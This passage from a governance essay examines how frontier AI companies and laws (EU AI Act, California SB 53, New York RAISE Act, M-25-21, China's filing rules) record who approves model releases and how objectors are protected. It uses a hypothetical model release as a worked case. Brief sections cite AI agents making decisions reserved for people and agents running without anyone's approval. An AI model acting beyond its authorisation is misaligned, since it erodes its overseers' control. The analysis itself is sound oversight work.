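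Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had not been the source of a leak to the press. They argued that colleagues were now afraid to do things that had been an ordinary part of the job, such as disagreeing openly and consulting independent experts. If normal conduct could become grounds for dismissal within a month, they wrote, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is".

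ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals, calling the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust", and that the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Staff may have shared information informally for years, with their managers' knowledge, while a written rule forbade it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such information, since a careless disclosure could help somebody steal a model or attack its users. The dispute is about which outside contacts OpenAI had authorised. At least some were part of Korbak's work, since he had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

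The dispute would have been much easier to settle if there had been a short record of each disclosure, stating what the researcher wanted to share, with whom, and which manager agreed. The researchers could then have pointed to a manager's approval, or OpenAI could have pointed to its absence. Without such records, employees have to infer the rule from who gets dismissed, and cautious people will probably infer a stricter rule than the company intended.

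OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the three safety researchers was not that they had objected to a release, so the case does not prove that someone who writes a dissent report would risk dismissal. But an employee who saw them lose their jobs may still soften her dissent report out of fear, and the reviewers would not know what she had left out.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. In an Atlantic essay, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, dissent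 reports added to the same schedule would mostly be rushed.

Anthropic staff have reportedly made the same complaint. In November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarised an Axios report that staff at both companies feared their newest internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the race to develop AI ahead of safety. The report does not establish how many of their colleagues agree, and people who are content with a company's decisions have less reason to talk to journalists.

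Anthropic's written protections are more specific than most. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a further policy to protect them from retaliation. Version 2.2 also barred the company from using non-disparagement agreements (which forbid criticism of an employer) to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy with more channels, including one for asking informally whether something might be a violation.

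Such an inquiry is useful because it lets somebody raise a doubt without accusing anyone. But it still concerns possible violations, and the hardest objections are often to decisions that follow every rule. Osei thought that four days of testing were too few, but she did not claim that Castellan had broken Tarnside's policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to give staff ways to raise other concerns about the policy, including the overall level of risk, but it put the protection from retaliation in the part about reporting violations.

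Anonymity can make an objection to a release easier to dismiss. Osei's objection was credible because she ran the adversarial testing and knew how many days her team had lost. Those details would have identified her even if she had left off her name, but without them Castellan could have dismissed the warning as uninformed. A company that wants objections from its best-informed staff therefore has to protect people it can identify. It could start by having somebody outside the release team, such as a board member, review any dismissal, demotion or poor performance rating that an objector receives in the following year.

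## What laws and proposals require AI developers to record

Laws last longer than voluntary protections, which a company can drop as easily as it adopts them. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on what AI developers must record. Frontier developers must describe their tests, risk assessments and how they make decisions, but none of these laws requires them to record the name of the person who approved a release.

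### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for *high-risk* systems, which it defines mainly by their use. The high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so it would cover the hospital group's tool if the hospitals were in the EU. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

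The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written quality management system, including record-keeping procedures and "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". It doesn't require the framework to name anyone. A framework stating that "the product committee approves releases" would probably satisfy it, even though the hospital's process failed because it had four committees with no owner above them.

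Individuals must sign some of the other documents. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the responsible persons to date and sign test reports. According to the annex published by the Future of Life Institute, the supplier must also draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act, giving the name and function of whoever signs it. This declaration is the closest thing in the Act to a sign-off, but it states that the system meets the legal requirements, has no field for objections, and makes the company responsible, not the signer. A tester could sign the report on the triage tool and a compliance manager could sign the declaration without anyone recording who thought the limited data on patients over eighty was good enough.

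The supplier must keep the declaration, the technical documents and the quality management documents available to national authorities for ten years, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 18*.

The hospital group would have its own duties as the *deployer*, the organisation using the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that a deployer should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide and when they must step in, and that an organisation chart does not prove compliance.

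Article 26 would help the nurses, because somebody with authority would have to watch how the tool performed. But it does not require the hospital to record who decided to start using the tool, or who extended it to four more sites in May. The hospital must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, so in October it could delete the 9 April entry, unless another law required the hospital to keep it or the hospital expected a lawsuit.

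### The EU code for the most advanced models

Tarn-4 is a general-purpose model, so these articles would apply to it only as part of a high-risk system, such as a triage tool built by a customer. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a voluntary code of practice gives companies a simple way to show that they comply.

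The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, the chairs who led the drafting write that they expected it to apply to between five and fifteen companies. A company that signs the code may develop, sell or use such a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. By the day the model goes on sale, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to include:

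- a detailed justification for accepting the risks
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still send these reasons without delay. This makes it harder for the company to write its reasons after seeing how the first weeks went. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

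The code also sets out how companies should divide responsibility. Under one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for managing them. At least one other executive, who runs neither, must monitor how they do so. At Tarnside, Osei could report to that executive instead of to Castellan, which would give her objection a better chance of succeeding, though the code would not give the monitoring executive a veto.

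All these responsibilities belong to positions rather than named people, so a company could describe its decision without naming anybody, as in "The safety committee reviewed the tests and the leadership approved the release." An approval record could supply the name. The code comes close to requiring such a record, because companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management, but they may wait to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. The ten-year retention rule covers technical descriptions, test results and safeguards, but the code sets no period for the key decisions. Companies must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

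A company that breaks the code does not automatically break the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and, according to DLA Piper (2025), the internal governance practices they use to make sure staff follow it. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

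When they release a model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part, ZwillGen notes. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

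SB 53 requires developers to have a process for deployment decisions, but not to name the person who approves them. A developer that publishes a promise to have its chief executive review every release could face a penalty for lying about whether it kept the promise, but the law does not require it to keep the approval record that would show whether it did.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe the material they had reviewed before signing. The statement would not have identified who approved each release, but it would have given the attorney general an executive to question. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 does not require an equivalent signature. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act"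 Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 only partly or vaguely matched ten principles of AI governance, including accountability.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to a manager or the authorities. Osei has such a job, but it is much less clear whether "delay two weeks" describes a specific and substantial danger, so the law might not protect her in an ordinary disagreement about testing.

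New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it closely resembles SB 53, and it does not require the approver's name either. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the attorney general. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act leaves out whistleblower protections and outside audits.

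### Where a rule does require a person

US federal agencies must identify a decision-maker when they use AI themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output largely determines whether someone receives a benefit. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which includes a review by staff who did not develop the system and an official's acceptance of the remaining risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only by determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track the waivers and report them to the budget office.

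The written waiver is useful because people might otherwise decide informally to skip a safeguard, as TSB's staff did when they tested only one data centre. But the memorandum binds agencies, not developers. If an agency bought Tarn-4, the record would include the name of the official who accepted the risk of using it, but not the name of the executive who released it.

In China, rules in force since March 2022 require providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of starting the service. Later rules extended filing to many generative AI services. The company must name the person responsible for the algorithm's security and submit its own assessment of the algorithm. The public register lists the company, the algorithm and its purpose, but not the responsible person.

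The Chinese rules give the regulator the name of a person to contact, which a Californian framework would not. But that person is responsible for security in general and may not have approved any particular release. The rules also do not require the company to record internal objections, and the company answers to a government that uses the same rules to control political content.

| Rule | Who must be named | What must be written down | Who may read it | How long it is kept | Cost of a breach |
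|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, suppliers of high-risk systems | Signers of test reports and of the declaration | Quality management system, technical documents, declaration | National authorities | 10 years | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, deployers | No approver; competent people must oversee use | Automatic logs | Deployer and authorities | At least 6 months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
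| EU code, advanced models | Nobody; roles only | Reasons for proceeding, how the company decided, key decisions | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | 10 years for technical documents, 5 for incidents | None under the code; up to €15 million or 3% under the Act |
| California, SB 53 | No approver | Framework, risk summaries, incidents | Public and state officials | 5 years for redacted text | Up to $1 million per violation |
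| New York, RAISE Act | No approver | Much the same as California | Public and state officials | 5 years for redacted text | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US agencies, M-25-21 | Official who accepts the risk; officer who grants a waiver | Impact assessment, waivers | Agency and budget office | Federal records schedules | No fine; the agency must stop using the system |
| China, algorithm filing | Person responsible for algorithm security | Self-assessment and filing | Regulator; public register without the name | At least 6 months for network logs | Fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |

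### The proposal in "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes naming a person, rather than a committee or job title, for every consequential decision about frontier AI. The company would write a record before acting on the decision. Its five parts would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards.

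An independent supervisor would read the whole record and the public would read a summary. For Tarn-4, the two versions might look like this:

| Part | Supervisor's version | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test report 88 and the names of the people who produced it | Withheld, with a reason and an end date |
| Challenge | Osei's objection and Castellan's reply | Somebody objected, and Marta Castellan overrode the objection |
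| Decision | Castellan approved the release on 12 November | The same |
| Reversibility | Tarnside can switch off access but cannot undo an attack | Withheld, with a reason and an end date |
| Outcome | Full findings on the hospital break-in | A customer's employee used the model in a break-in |

Tarnside could fill in the first four parts on 12 November but would have to add the last in January. Before then, it would need to lock the earlier entries, for instance with a hash chain, so that nobody could rewrite the reasons once the outcome was known.

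Whoever challenges the decision should not depend on it for their pay or promotion. The record should show whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues want objectors to be protected like workers on a Toyota production line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished.

A serious accident, or credible signs that the process had failed, would trigger a public review. Reviewers would judge the decision rather than its outcome, asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. If they judged outcomes, approvers might behave like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing to operate on very sick patients.

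Castellan would pass most of this review. Her record lists the evidence, admits that nobody knew how the model would withstand longer attacks, and answers Osei in writing. If Osei kept her job and her prospects, Castellan would pass all of it. But Castellan's answer might still have been bad, because a stricter filter can have new weaknesses that tests of the old filter would not reveal. The reviewers would also need to ask whether a competent person could have found the answer convincing. Otherwise companies will learn to pass the review by replying promptly and politely to warnings they intend to ignore.

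Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not test whether such records work. They collected fifty older mechanisms, such as the football referee and the Roman veto, and acknowledge that these illustrate their principles but do not prove that they would transfer to AI. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Secrecy and the safety of named staff

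A company has good reasons to keep parts of a record secret. If Tarnside published the finding that nobody had tried attacks lasting more than a day, criminals would learn what to try. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and let the company withhold a record's content, but not the fact that the record exists.

The arrangement depends on the supervisor, who does not exist yet. The paper proposes that companies start by publishing on their own, so at first nobody outside the company would see the evidence. The public would read that Castellan overrode an objection but couldn't tell whether the objection was trivial. The paper warns that if a record "can change nothing, the name is decoration", and voluntary publication could fail in that way. For models sold in the EU, the AI Office could provide some of the missing oversight, since it already receives unredacted reports on them and could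 ask for the approval record too.

Publishing an approver's name can also expose that person to threats. After a suicide or a terrorist attack involving a chatbot, strangers might find Castellan's home address within hours. The paper says that a published map of who holds which power "also shows where to apply pressure", but it does not work out how to protect the people on it. Its requirement that approvers be senior helps, because a chief operating officer's name is usually public already and her company can pay for security. For less senior approvers, a company could publish the role and give the name only to the supervisor. This would reduce accountability only a little, since the supervisor could still question the person.

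Objectors have more to fear from their own managers, who would know Osei's name even if the public summary left it out. Someone the managers don't control would have to enforce the rule against punishing critics.

### Choices made before the release

By the time Castellan read the file on Tarn-4, other people had made decisions she could not easily reverse. Suppose that in June a research manager chose to train the model on thousands of hacking exercises because they made it better at programming. Removing its hacking ability in November would have taken three months of retraining. Castellan could still change the filter, the customers or the date, but the manager had made the most important choice in June.

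Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want records of the earlier decisions that made it inevitable, such as which training environments the company filtered, which tests it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. Recording these is right in principle, but it makes the other problems worse. If Tarnside recorded 300 decisions for each model and each record took two hours to write and review, that would take 600 hours per model, and people would start signing without reading. The records would also name many junior employees.

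A narrower rule would have developers record a choice only if it would be slow or expensive to undo, and have a senior person sign for it. This would cover the June decision but not the choice of a test's file format. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, has developers run lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, and before they give a model new tools or let new teams use it. Developers could make these records at the same points.

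People may no longer be making some of these earlier decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a person who formally authorises a decision may simply accept what an AI agent recommends. It proposes that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, and any case in which an agent made one anyway. They could also plant flawed proposals among the real ones and report how many the approver rejected. If Castellan rejected only 4 of 20 planted proposals, her name on the other records would be very weak evidence that she had made those decisions herself.

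Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register for agents that keep running after a decision, in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved. The survey was run for a company that sells control tools, and they advise treating the figure as rough.

### An outsider with the power to stop a release

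If Osei's managers overrule her and the public sees only a summary, someone else needs the power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that no frontier company has yet described who outside it can stop anything. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. These evaluators could look and warn, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think they would lack independent funding, a set of escalating measures, and the power to halt anything.

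The paper proposes all three. Companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The supervisor could stop actions on a short published list, including training runs above a set size, releases above a set capability level, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

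The companies would also commit in advance to the checks they must complete before the next step. This would have helped Osei. If Tarnside had published that every new filter needs ten days of testing, Castellan could not have presented four days as an ordinary judgment and would have had to override a public rule in her own name.

The paper acknowledges that a company can escape an expensive contract-based stop by leaving the agreement or moving the work abroad. It suggests that the stops should take effect only once enough companies have signed, and that lasting control of the most powerful systems will require a law. Even with a law, regulators may not use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but had not used its strongest power when the bank collapsed in 2023.

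Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. But the company does not have to give the AI Office its reasons for releasing the model until launch day, so officials may first read them when millions of people are already using the model and it is too late to prevent a bad release.

An earlier check could come from the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and a second part in November. The second part outlined legislation that would let the US government block risky training. A company's executives could not overrule the government's refusal, which would come early enough to affect choices like the one Tarnside's research manager made in June. The legislation would not by itself identify who at the company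 had chosen to go ahead. If officials let a dangerous run proceed, an inquiry would need a record of the executive's decision to start it and another of the official's decision not to stop it.
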